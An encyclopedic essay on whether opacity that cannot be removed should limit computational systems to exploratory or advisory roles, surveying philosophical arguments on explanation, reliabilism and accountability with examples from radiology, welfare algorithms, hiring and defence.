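# Whether opacity that cannot be removed should limit how computational systems are used

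## What opacity is and what roles a system can be given

Opacity is a lack of access to, or understanding of, the steps and reasons by which a system reaches a result. Its opposite, transparency, comes in degrees and in several forms. Many computer systems give good results by steps that no person can follow. A hospital may own a program that spots tumours on chest X-rays about as well as its doctors do, while nobody on the staff or at the manufacturer can explain how it tells a tumour from an old scar. Someone must still decide whether to use the program to look for research ideas, to advise a radiologist, or to clear patients without one. People disagree about whether opacity should limit a system's use, especially when nobody can remove it.

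The debate is mostly about computer simulations and machine-learning models. A computer simulation calculates, step by step, how something such as the climate changes over time according to rules or equations that scientists have written down. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of an X-ray, into an output, such as a score. Its weights are numbers that set how much each part of the calculation counts. Training automatically adjusts the weights, over many examples, until the outputs come close to the desired ones. A neural network is a machine-learning model made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a small fixed transformation to the sum and passes on the result. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks,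 Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns.

### Humphreys's definitions and a restatement

Most later work starts from two definitions that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every element of it that bears on whether to accept the result. It is essentially opaque to that person if someone of that nature could never know all those elements. The first kind of opacity can be temporary, since a student who cannot follow a sorting program on Monday may understand it by Friday, but study cannot remove essential opacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) adds that essential opacity holds for every agent of the same nature, so a hospital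 could not remove it by hiring a more capable analyst.

Humphreys held that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce. He was dismissive of the reply that someone could "in principle" do the computations by hand.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, made the definitions more exact by treating a computation as a long argument for its result. To know the argument, a person must have access to its steps and be able to survey them, which means checking each one against a set of rules in a finite time. A person may lack access because the computer discards its intermediate results before anyone sees them, or may be unable to survey the steps because the computer keeps them all and there are far too many to check. Their example of a transparent process is a program, written in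 machine code, that prints a single greeting. A programmer who knows the processor's circuits can justify every step.

Durán and Formanek also asked what "impossible" means in the definition of essential opacity. If it means logically impossible, hardly anything qualifies, since a being that checks a trillion steps involves no contradiction. If it means physically impossible, the definition has to specify a physical theory. They settled on a common-sense reading, in which something is impossible if humans can't do it with finite time, space and mental capacity.

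Philosophers have since applied the idea to machine learning. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) extends it to deep neural networks, where people cannot follow in reasonable time either the computations that train a network or those that turn an input into an output. Networks also raise a difficulty that simulations mostly lack. The people who write a climate simulation choose its variables and know which one stands for sea temperature, but nobody assigned a meaning to a network's weights. Humphreys later called this "representational opacity", and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) concludes from it that no one can tell how such a model accounts for its subject.

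### Why a complete record of the steps is not enough

Suppose a network performs one billion multiplications to score one X-ray. A person reading one multiplication a second, day and night, would need about 32 years to read them all. Large language models, which generate text, need far more. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, puts the figure at billions of computations for every word in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

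After the 32 years, the reader would know that every multiplication was correct but not why the film scored high. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar case. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody would know how to find turbulence or temperature in it.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, turned the point into an objection to both definitions. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every computation in a simulation and has checked them all. She may know that a variable passed 1 at some step, and know the values that it and two other variables had one step earlier, without grasping that those values are the reason it passed 1. She also may not be able to tell what would have happened if one of them had been different. Beisbart's real example is HadCM3, a British climate model that projected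 a 0.44-metre rise in global sea level between 1990 and 2100. A scientist can explain the figure in outline, from the starting conditions, the model's equations and the evidence that the program solves them properly. Without rerunning the program, it is extremely hard to say how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently.

Beisbart therefore calls a method opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. His criticism is sound, and it matters in practice because a manufacturer that hands over a full log of a computation may give people access to it without helping them understand it.

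### Four senses of "cannot be removed"

Opacity is insurmountable when no available remedy can remove it. The obstacle may be logic, the limits of human minds, current methods, or cost. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish these obstacles, but a rule that suits one can be wrong for the others.

Logicians can prove that some questions about programs have no general method of solution. In *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dantsin and Wolpert (2024) proved this for recurrent networks, which process sequences and may run indefinitely. Their proof concerns properties that depend only on which outputs go with which inputs, such as robustness to small changes in the input. They defined an idealised network with unlimited memory, showed that such networks can compute exactly what general-purpose computers can, and then applied Rice's theorem, a classic result on what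 programs can decide about other programs. So no procedure can determine, for every such network, whether it has a given property of this kind, unless all of them have it or none does.

The proof does not rule out tests that work on restricted classes of network. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also argues that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether traits such as being moral or safely contained are decidable for an arbitrary machine.

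A rule that restricted only logically insurmountable opacity would apply to few systems. For example, it would not restrict a network that scores X-ray images. The network accepts images of a fixed size and always finishes, so any question about its scores could in principle be answered by running it on every possible image. Nobody could ever carry out this check, because with a million pixels and 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has about 2.4 million digits.

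Essential opacity comes from the limits of human minds, and a rule based on it would restrict too many systems. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, discusses a swinging pendulum, whose angle θ obeys the equation d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0, where L is the pendulum's length and g the acceleration due to gravity. For wide swings, a computer usually solves the equation numerically, in more steps than anyone would check, so the process is essentially opaque by Humphreys's standard. For small swings, sin θ is nearly equal to θ (at 10 degrees they differ by half a percent), and a student can write down the answer, θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t), and verify it. A rule against every process too long for a person to survey would confine the wide-swing program to suggesting ideas, even though it uses textbook physics.

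In a survey of present methods, Barez and colleagues report that explanations of what happens inside a network are often incomplete, because a pathway that researchers have identified may be only one of several that produce the behaviour. Most methods for tracing these pathways explain a single word or word fragment of output and have trouble with behaviour that unfolds over a long text. Barez and colleagues consider these open challenges, not fundamental barriers. An agency that barred a network from some task in 2026 because nobody could trace how it produced its scores should therefore reconsider when better tools arrive. Setting a review date makes sense for this obstacle, but it does little for a climate simulation with more steps than a person could check in a lifetime.

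A system can be opaque because explaining its outputs takes too much work. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when it traced Claude's computations, people needed a few hours to understand the pathways found for a prompt of only tens of words, and the method captured only a fraction of the computation. If explaining an X-ray score took similar effort, a hospital that reads 300 films a day could not afford to explain every score, but an inquiry into one patient's death could easily afford to explain one. A law that excused only impossible explanations would still require the hospital to explain every score. If the law excused all expensive explanations, the manufacturer might not have to give one even at the inquiry.

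The common division between opacity "in practice" and "in principle" blurs these differences. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, count a system as opaque in principle if, among other things, the mathematics that governs it is not yet known. A discovery could end that kind of opacity, so it belongs with opacity due to present methods, not with opacity due to the limits of human memory, which no discovery will remove.

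### Secrecy

Some opacity exists only because someone withholds information. A bank that scores loan applicants on five weighted factors, for example, can remove the opacity by publishing the weights. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls this "shallow" opacity, where the people affected by a system do not know what it does. In "standard black box" opacity, the analysts do not know either, and in "deep" opacity, they cannot possibly know.

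Disclosure does much less to explain a neural network. The designers already have the weights and training data and can see all of the training procedure, yet *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) observes that they may still not understand how the network learns. Publishing the weights would put outsiders in the same position as the designers. Outsiders could then run their own tests, which may be worthwhile, but a patient still would not learn why a film scored high.

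### Three roles for one system

In an exploratory role, a system proposes ideas or candidates, which people check by other means before anyone relies on them. For example, suppose a network gives each chest X-ray a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of a tumour. Researchers might run it over 20 years of old films, find high scores on some that radiologists had called clear, and then check medical records to see whether those patients later fell ill. The evidence comes from the records, so if the network was wrong, the researchers have lost some time.

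In an advisory role, the system gives a recommendation or a score and a person makes the decision. For example, a radiologist sees a score of 0.83 beside a film, studies the film and decides whether to order a scan.

In a deciding role, the output takes effect without a person judging the case. The hospital might file every film that scores below 0.05 as normal and send those patients home, or let a software agent book scans for everyone whose film scores above 0.6. The word "deciding" does not imply that the machine deliberates; Wood and Rebera insist that machines execute processes and do not decide anything.

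The weights and the opacity are the same in each case, but the safeguards that could stop a mistake from harming the patient differ. Wood and Rebera make this comparison using a system that identifies threats. If the system assists security staff and flags an unarmed man, an officer reviews the footage, sees no weapon, and takes no further action. If the system is part of a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, the same mistake may kill him, possibly when the weapon is too far away for anyone to call it off. The example assumes that the officer has the time and independence to disagree with the system, which may not always be true.

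A role therefore belongs to a use of the system rather than to the system itself, and a single output can have two roles. If the hospital also sorts the radiologist's queue by the network's score, the score serves as advice on the diagnosis and also determines who waits.

There are four positions on which of these roles an opaque system may hold. The first is that a system whose reasons nobody can examine may explore and advise, but a person must make the decisions. The opposite view is that a good, well-tested record is enough for any role. It draws on the computational reliabilism of Durán and Formanek, who hold that a result may be believed if the process behind it is reliable, even when nobody can follow its steps. A third proposal is to avoid the dilemma by using interpretable models wherever the stakes are high, because they are simple enough for a person to read how they reach each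 result. The fourth position is that the answer depends on what knowledge is missing. The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes knowledge of the rule a system follows, of how its code carries out that rule, and of what happened in a particular run.

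## The case for keeping opaque systems to exploration and advice

People who want to restrict opaque systems usually accept that these systems can be accurate. They object to letting such a system make certain decisions, because accuracy does not give the people affected everything they have a right to. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some decisions must be open to correction, challenge and justification.
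2. To correct, challenge or justify a decision, people need the reasons for it in a form they can read.
3. Nobody can obtain such reasons from an insurmountably opaque system.
4. Such a system must therefore not make those decisions.

The first premise covers only decisions that someone needs to have explained, such as a prisoner's sentence, and not a chess program's choice of move. The third premise usually rests on the limits of present methods or of human minds, and a restriction based on present methods should end when better methods are developed.

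The conclusion still allows opaque systems to be used for exploration, because the evidence there comes from other sources, and usually for advice as well. A radiologist who orders a scan after seeing a network's score can give her own reasons, such as a shadow with a ragged edge. But if her only reason is that the network gave the film 0.83, she can't explain the decision any better than the network's designers can, and the argument counts against that kind of advice too.

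### Faults that stay hidden until they do harm

Anyone who can read the rule a system follows can look for mistakes in it. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes an algorithm that the Australian government used to detect overpaid welfare. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights. Suppose a fruit picker earns 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six. The algorithm credits her with 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing and had a right to benefits, and the government sends her a debt notice. Someone who reads the rule and knows about seasonal work can quickly see the fault. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken notices without learning how the system had processed their own case.

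Nobody can read a neural network's rule in its code. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, gives the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. No line of code mentioned the moon, so no reviewer could have found the mistake there. Developers generally find such faults only through extensive testing, and they have to think of the right test. This fault was easy to explain afterwards because of the moon's colour and shape, but many others are subtler.

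Finding the cause of a fault may not be enough to repair it. As Buijsman admits, engineers can do little to a network except retrain it on different data. Newer methods let them adjust specific parts of a network, but the parts interact and the effects are hard to predict.

The Australian case also weakens this support a little, because the rule was simple and the government still sent out many mistaken notices before the public learned of the method. A readable rule can help people find a fault early only if someone reads it. How much danger opacity adds depends on how many faults testing can find.

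### Reasons that a person can contest

Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to represent her interests to those with power over her, plan around their rules, and get their mistakes corrected. This ability matters most in institutions such as courts and welfare offices, where people cannot escape a bad rule by going elsewhere.

In 2009 Washington, D.C., tried to improve its schools by introducing IMPACT, a model that scored teachers. The city used the scores as an input when it decided whom to fire, and teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. A teacher who does not know what counted against her cannot show that her score is wrong or work out what to do differently in her next job.

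IMPACT formally only advised, so the example supports restricting more than automated decisions. It is a less clear example of opacity that cannot be removed, because the model was proprietary as well as complex, and its makers could have reduced the opacity by publishing it.

Vredenburgh argues that most job applicants would struggle to contest an unfair decision without an explanation, even if they had evidence of unfairness. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest mark, on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, used that fact to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh says that most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not know what to make of such a score. For example, an employer may treat a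 credit score as a sign of trustworthiness. An applicant who does not know this cannot object that credit scores are a poor sign of it.

Vredenburgh demands fairly modest explanations. Decision-makers owe people the general rules, the reasons for them, and free help from experts, much as a caseworker helps someone through the welfare system. They do not have to trace how a system produced each result. Creel calls knowledge of the general rules functional transparency. For a neural network, it might come from a simpler model with explicit rules, which engineers test against the network on new cases to see whether the outputs match.

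If the match is close enough, the third premise fails for that network, and the network may keep a deciding role. Vredenburgh accepts that for some systems the simple rules will be vague and partly wrong. The consequences then depend on the kind of decision. When stakes are high and the decision imposes a harm or withholds an entitlement, the right to explanation rules out an opaque procedure if people have no chance to learn how to meet its rules. When the decision distributes a benefit, such as a job, looser explanations are enough if they leave all competitors equally well placed.

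Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead of demanding reasons, because the explanations people want may be impossible to extract. Vredenburgh, by contrast, would give up using a network in the gravest cases if nobody could get reasons out of it.

### Officials who have to answer for a decision

An official who refuses a visa should be able to explain the refusal to the applicant or a judge. If she relied on an opaque system, she can only report its output. Buijsman describes how the blame then moves from the person to the system, where the inquiry stops because nobody knows why the system erred. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone's responsibility disappears when this happens. Even if someone remains responsible, a minister may accept the blame for a bad system and still be unable to tell a citizen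 why she lost her benefits.

Governments have a further reason to care about opacity. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises a paper by the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that people must be able to know how those who govern them use their power, and to challenge it if necessary. Opaque systems may make that impossible. On this view, even a government that always reached the right result would fall short of what democracy requires if its method were secret or unreadable.

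In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that no system is wholly beyond understanding. A system's makers chose its purpose and its operators judged it fit for that purpose, so both can explain those choices. If a lender's model has learned that well-dressed borrowers repay more often, a lender that examines the model properly should reject it, because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. The lender can do this without tracing individual loan decisions. Kroll calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice by whoever controls it.

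Kroll is right that an agency must answer for the systems it buys, but it could answer only for how well an opaque system works in general. A borrower might accept that a lender's model works well overall and still believe that it got her case wrong, and the lender could not tell her whether it had.

### How far the holders of this view go

The best-known official statement of this case is the House of Lords' *AI in the UK* (2018), in which the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called it unacceptable to deploy any system that could have a substantial impact on a person's life unless it can generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. The committee said this might mean delaying some uses of deep neural networks until someone finds a solution. It also wanted regulators in some safety-critical fields to have the power to require more transparent systems, even if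 those systems were less accurate. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's summary, *To Lead in AI, House of Lords Urges UK to stay nimble*, some witnesses had warned that such rules would hold back useful systems in critical fields, while others feared that people would be unable to contest decisions made by black boxes.

In the *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (June 2018), UK ministers agreed that transparency is important but warned that too much emphasis on it could deter development and that in deep learning it could be "prohibitively difficult". They wanted to weigh it against the benefits of AI. The committee had already accepted that nobody could yet explain such networks thoroughly, so the point about difficulty does not answer its conclusion that some uses should wait. The point about benefits does answer it, because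 waiting would delay those benefits.

Taken literally, the committee's recommendation also restricts advice. A risk score that a judge reads before sentencing could have a substantial impact on the defendant's life, even though the judge makes the decision. But the committee asked for a delay, not a permanent ban, so the restriction depends on how well present methods can explain a system. By that test, the delay would still apply to large networks in 2026, since Barez and colleagues report that explanations of what happens inside them are often incomplete.

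In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues that demands for explainable AI wrongly focus on the system instead of the decision. A parent expects a daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly began to dance, and it would be strange to require that the child herself be "explicable". The need for reasons depends on the decision and the harm it can do, whoever or whatever makes it. Robbins would therefore have people identify which decisions need reasons and not use machine learning for those. A bank could still automate loan refusals with rules written by programmers, because anyone can read them. It could use an opaque network to block suspicious card payments, since the customer can confirm that a payment was genuine. Robbins would thus let opaque systems make decisions where a mistake does little damage.

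Robbins adds that explainable machine learning would defeat its own purpose. If a network gave its reasons for each loan refusal, someone would have to check that they were acceptable, so the bank would need to know which considerations are acceptable. It could then write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need the network. However, a bank may know that income and debt are proper grounds without knowing how much weight each deserves, and training on past loans can supply the weights. If the resulting model uses only a few factors, people can read it.

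Two of Robbins's medical examples show how hard it is to sort decisions by the harm they can do. In the first, a network classifies moles. Robbins sees no need for it to give reasons, because doctors cannot easily describe what a malignant mole looks like, and a positive result leads only to a biopsy. But a patient whose cancer is classified as harmless gets no biopsy. As Robbins points out, the network is less accurate on dark skin, so patients with dark skin face more of this risk. In the second example, a program detects signs of cardiac arrest in emergency calls. It was 93 percent accurate, against 73 percent for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. Robbins argues that it cannot cause harm, because without it the operator would have missed the same arrests, but concedes in a footnote that operators might come to depend on it and miss arrests they would once have caught.

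Buijsman draws a different line, based on how closely a system's output matches the final decision. If a system recommends "reject this claim" and an employee only checks the recommendation, the employee may have no reasons of her own. Buijsman would avoid such arrangements and prefers one at a health insurer, where a system automatically pays high-scoring claims and sends the rest to employees, who judge them without its help. Any claimant who is refused can then ask a person for the reasons. Another system helps doctors diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by suggesting which tests would reduce their uncertainty. The doctors base their diagnosis on the test results and can explain it without mentioning the system.

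The insurer's system makes the decision whenever it pays a claim, and Buijsman allows this because a claimant who is paid has nothing to contest. So Buijsman would permit some automated decisions and forbid some advice. This position fits the numbered argument better than a simple distinction between advising and deciding, because the argument's purpose is to protect people's access to reasons, which human approval of a decision does not guarantee.

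Even some defenders of opacity accept limits in medicine. In *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, Herrera and Calderón (2025) argue that institutions can use appeal processes, audits and explanations suited to each audience to govern opacity they cannot remove. In their example, a hospital checks chest X-rays for abnormalities with a network that nobody can interpret. The hospital restricts the network's autonomous use, staff document each diagnostic decision, and patients keep the right to consult a human expert.

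### Opacity joined to autonomy

Opacity is more dangerous in a system that acts by itself, because no officer is there to notice that the man it flagged as a threat is unarmed. Wood and Rebera point out that opacity also makes mistakes harder to prevent beforehand. If a commander knew that a weapon mistook umbrellas for rifles, she could keep it out of city streets. But people can't choose limits like that when they don't know what might cause a mistake.

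Wood and Rebera conclude that people should use a more predictable system, or do the work themselves, unless an opaque system clearly improves matters. They still defend the use of opaque systems by people with trained judgment. They treat judgment as a limited resource that tiredness and overload use up. Their example is a commander who can manage her current threats but would lose control if the enemy opened another front. She may then hand an opaque system a narrow task, such as finding and shooting down incoming missiles and drones, to save her judgment for everything else.

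A commander who uses an opaque system should know how it tends to behave, as a good handler knows an animal. Her superiors should withhold the system from officers who lack the character to use it well. An officer who delegates tasks to it should have almost no capacity for judgment left by the end of the day. If she has more, she delegated more than she needed to.

Wood and Rebera support these proposals with argument, not trials, and the proposals would be demanding for the commander. She has to judge how tired she is when tiredness makes that hardest, and Wood and Rebera warn that automation bias may distort her view of the risks. An officer who rarely uses a system also has few chances to learn how it behaves, although exercises could help. Their case is strongest for missile defence, where a person may be too slow and wasting an interceptor does less harm than missing a missile. It is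 much weaker for a system that might shoot at people.

### The cost of restriction

Restricting an opaque system to advice can lead to deaths when the system is better than the people it would replace. Suppose radiologists miss 10 of every 100 tumours, and a network would find 8 of those 10. If the network may only advise, and the radiologists overrule it in half of those 8 cases, 4 patients go home with a tumour that the network had found. The hospital also pays radiologists to read films that the network could have cleared.

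Buijsman argues that a system's accuracy in tests is a poor guide to the results of using it, because people who work with it may follow its mistakes or ignore its good advice. This gives only limited support for restricting opaque systems, because if the trouble comes from people checking the system badly, a hospital could solve it by removing the human check. Buijsman also concedes that when an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, no argument from outcomes counts against using it.

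A better reply is that a hospital can often get much of the benefit of an opaque system while still basing diagnoses on reasons a person can give. Buijsman cites a Swedish breast-screening trial that replaced one of the usual two radiologists with an AI system working independently. If either the system or the remaining radiologist suspected cancer, the patient went for further tests. This procedure found more cancers with much less work, and the final diagnosis did not depend on the system.

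Holders of this view can also argue that some people should be given reasons even if this makes decisions less accurate. A defendant who receives the right sentence still has a complaint if nobody can tell him why he received it. This argument is convincing for punishment and the loss of benefits, but much less so for X-rays, since a patient whose tumour was missed would gladly have given up an explanation to have it found. Vredenburgh thinks a general ban on complex models would sacrifice too much, partly because accurate ones can help to distribute benefits fairly.

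### Where high stakes begin

A rule for "high-stakes" decisions must specify which decisions it covers, and phrases such as "substantial impact" are too vague to do this. Robbins admits that it would be very hard to show that a system carries no risk of harm, and that society would need some standard of acceptable risk. He expects people to consider each kind of decision separately and list the ones the rule covers, which might include loan refusals and prison sentences, for example, but not fraud alerts. A list is easier to apply than a general phrase, but someone still has to decide what goes on it.

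Vredenburgh's distinction between entitlements and benefits is useful here, and American law already treats the two differently. A lender must give its main reasons whenever it refuses credit. An employer has to justify its hiring procedure only when there is evidence of discrimination, such as a large gap between groups' hiring rates. Regulators' rule of thumb is to look for a group whose rate is 80 percent or less of the most successful group's. If a firm hires 50 of 100 men who apply and 30 of 100 women, the women's rate is 60 percent of the men's, and the firm has to justify its procedure.

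The same decision can matter more in one place than in another. Vredenburgh observes that a loan matters more where poorer people need credit to get an education, and that a detailed explanation matters less where banks use different scoring models. Someone rejected by one model can then apply to a bank that uses another. If every bank used the same model, one unexplained refusal could shut that person out of credit altogether. A regulator therefore cannot judge the stakes by examining the system alone.

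Sometimes nobody knows the stakes until after the decision. A hospital that sorts its X-ray queue by a network's score may delay the reading of a patient's X-ray from Tuesday to Thursday. For most patients the delay is harmless, but for someone with a collapsed lung it could be fatal, and the hospital will not know which kind of patient it has delayed until a radiologist reads the film. So it would have to set its rule for the whole queue with the worst case in mind.

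## The case for relying on opaque systems that perform well

Defenders of opaque systems argue that a doctor may believe a network's score for an X-ray if the process that produced it is reliable, and that she can have evidence of its reliability without following any of its steps. They compare this to a woman recognising her brother in a crowd. She cannot say how she recognised him, but nobody thinks she should therefore doubt that he is there.

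### Process reliabilism and its adaptation to computers

The philosopher Alvin Goldman turned this idea into a theory of justified belief, process reliabilism, in 1979. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. A reliable process may sometimes fail, and a single success is not enough to make a process reliable. Goldman used the example of an espresso machine. Suppose one machine makes a good cup 95 times out of 100 and another 30 times out of 100. Today's cup may taste equally good from either, but only the first machine gives its owner much reason to expect a good cup tomorrow.

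The original theory does not require people to know that the process is reliable. A patient who happens to pick the accurate home test from a shelf of mostly bad ones is justified in believing its result. Durán and Formanek found this unsuitable for science, where researchers spend much of their time checking their methods. Their computational reliabilism keeps Goldman's basic rule but also requires scientists to be able to give reasons for trusting the checks they rely on.

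Checking whether a program is reliable can lead to a chain of further checks. Schelling's model of segregation, for example, places two groups of households at random on a grid and lets a household move if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. If the program that picks the starting places does not pick at random, nobody should trust the results, even if the rest of the code is perfect. So someone has to check that program, and then the method of checking it. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

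### Four sources of support for one flu simulation

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of success and failure, and expert knowledge. None of them requires anyone to follow the computation itself. Their main example is a simulation of a flu epidemic in Italy by Marco Ajelli and colleagues. It represents individual Italians with realistic networks of contacts and calculates step by step who infects whom.

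Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly. For the flu simulation, programmers could run the code on an outbreak simple enough to work out by hand. Validation compares the program's results with the real world. Epidemiologists could model a past winter and see whether the simulated cases match hospital records.

In robustness analysis, researchers build models with different structures and check whether they give the same result. Ajelli and colleagues compared their simulation with GLEaM, which moves fractions of the population between map cells instead of representing individuals. Each cell is about 28 kilometres from north to south and is assigned to its nearest airport. Both models predicted that the epidemic would peak at nearly the same time, but GLEaM predicted infections in 5 to 10 percent more of the population because it assumes that people within a cell mix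 evenly.

Durán and Formanek conclude that the models' core structures correspond very well to the actual timing of the epidemic. That conclusion is too strong, because the evidence is only that the two models agree with each other. Both started from the same initial conditions, so an error in those would have made both predicted peaks wrong. The comparison does show that the predicted timing hardly depends on whether the model represents individuals.

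A technique's past success can also support trust in a simulation that uses it. The flu simulation estimates commuting between towns with a "gravity" model, in which more people travel between places that are large and close together. Transport researchers had already used such models successfully, which is some reason to trust this part of the program. However, Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good record in one field may fail in another. A commuting model that works in normal times might fail in an epidemic if frightened people stay at home.

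Finally, experts choose a simulation's assumptions and judge whether its results are plausible. Ajelli and colleagues expected the gap of 5 to 10 percent because they knew what GLEaM left out. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic. They consider verification and validation stronger, since these are based on mathematics. But they make an exception for climate science, where data for validation are scarce and researchers have to rely more on experts' judgment.

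### Why high accuracy is not enough

The argument needs changes before it covers machine learning, because a network that scores X-rays, for example, contains no equations about lungs to verify. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) replaces the four sources with three broader types of "reliability indicator": technical performance (including accuracy, error rates and data handling), the system's connection to established science, and the debates in which other researchers accept, limit or reject its results. Durán also defines reliability as a tendency to give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, not merely a good record so far.

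A face-recognition project shows why Durán wants more than accuracy. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. This means that, given one random photograph from each group, the network would rank the criminal's higher about 95 times in 100, though Durán reads it loosely as being right about 95 percent of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that the original result did not come from memorising the photographs.

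Durán argues that Wu and Zhang were still not justified in believing that anyone was a criminal. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, and the network was not connected to any research on these. Developers can also manufacture high accuracy fairly easily, since they choose the data and can adjust a network's settings until the score looks good.

This verdict is right, but it creates a difficulty for the theory. If a connection to established science matters because it helps predict whether a network will stay accurate on new faces, a large enough test on new faces could replace it. If the connection matters even when the network is certain to stay accurate, then something other than reliability justifies the belief. Durán leans towards the second view and says that Wu and Zhang lack justification however accurate their network is. People who want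 to limit systems to giving advice could agree with much of that, since they also think accuracy isn't all that matters.

Durán's more favourable example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical papers and databases for links between drugs and diseases. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. Other scientists objected that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and the researchers largely accepted that it might be dangerous for people with poor immunity. Further laboratory tests then supported the proposal. Durán counts this debate as part of what made the system reliable. But the system was used only to explore possible treatments, and much of the evidence for the drug came from tests outside it, so the case is weak evidence about whether such a system could prescribe.

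Durán does not say how many indicators are enough or which should prevail when they conflict. Two hospitals could therefore apply the theory to the same network and reach opposite conclusions.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

A more practical argument for relying on opaque systems comes from medicine. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors also adjust treatments for a patient's age or other illnesses in ways that go beyond the evidence from trials, and they often cannot explain exactly how they reached their judgment.

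London adds that relying on plausible explanations has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was false. Researchers also expected large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped a trial early when those who took them developed cancer and died at higher rates. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually have a theory of why each should work.

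London argues that careful testing is a better basis for trust in medicine than an explanation, because doctors often know only a few of the relevant causes. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all of them. London calls a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice".

The comparison with aspirin is limited because a tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, while a network's accuracy may change when a hospital buys a new scanner. London's conditions partly address this problem. Regulators would approve a system only for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for specific illnesses. Developers would test it on several datasets and then in trials that measure patients' health, and hospitals would keep auditing it once it was in use. London's argument therefore doesn't support buying a network because of one good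 score on old X-rays.

A network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die shows why the task has to be specific. It rated patients with asthma at lower risk than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. Rich Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model that people could read and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and would mislead a hospital only if the hospital used it to answer a different question, such as who could safely go without intensive care. This is a good reply, but it depends on someone noticing that the questions differ, which is easier when people can see how a model treats asthma.

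In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge that favouring interpretable systems is a prejudice. They argue that clinicians may prefer these systems to more accurate black boxes. This matters even to someone who cares only about patients' health, because an accurate system doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it.

### When a doctor may believe a result but not act on it

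Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply computational reliabilism to dose-AI, an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI is reliable, doctors are justified in believing that a dose it recommends is right. Durán and Jongsma doubt that a second program built to explain dose-AI could provide this justification by itself. The second program may also be opaque, so doctors would need a reason to trust its explanations.

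But they deny that a justified belief is enough to justify treatment. Suppose a reliable system warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, because an infection could be fatal. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups believe the warning and want to put safety first, so the system's accuracy cannot settle whether to treat the baby immediately.

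Patients also want different things. A system that ranks cancer treatments by how long patients survive may put a harsh treatment first, even if the patient would rather suffer less and die sooner. Durán and Jongsma want such a system to offer several options, with their risks and side effects, for doctor and patient to discuss. They insist that people stay involved in the decision, which in effect gives medical AI an advisory role.

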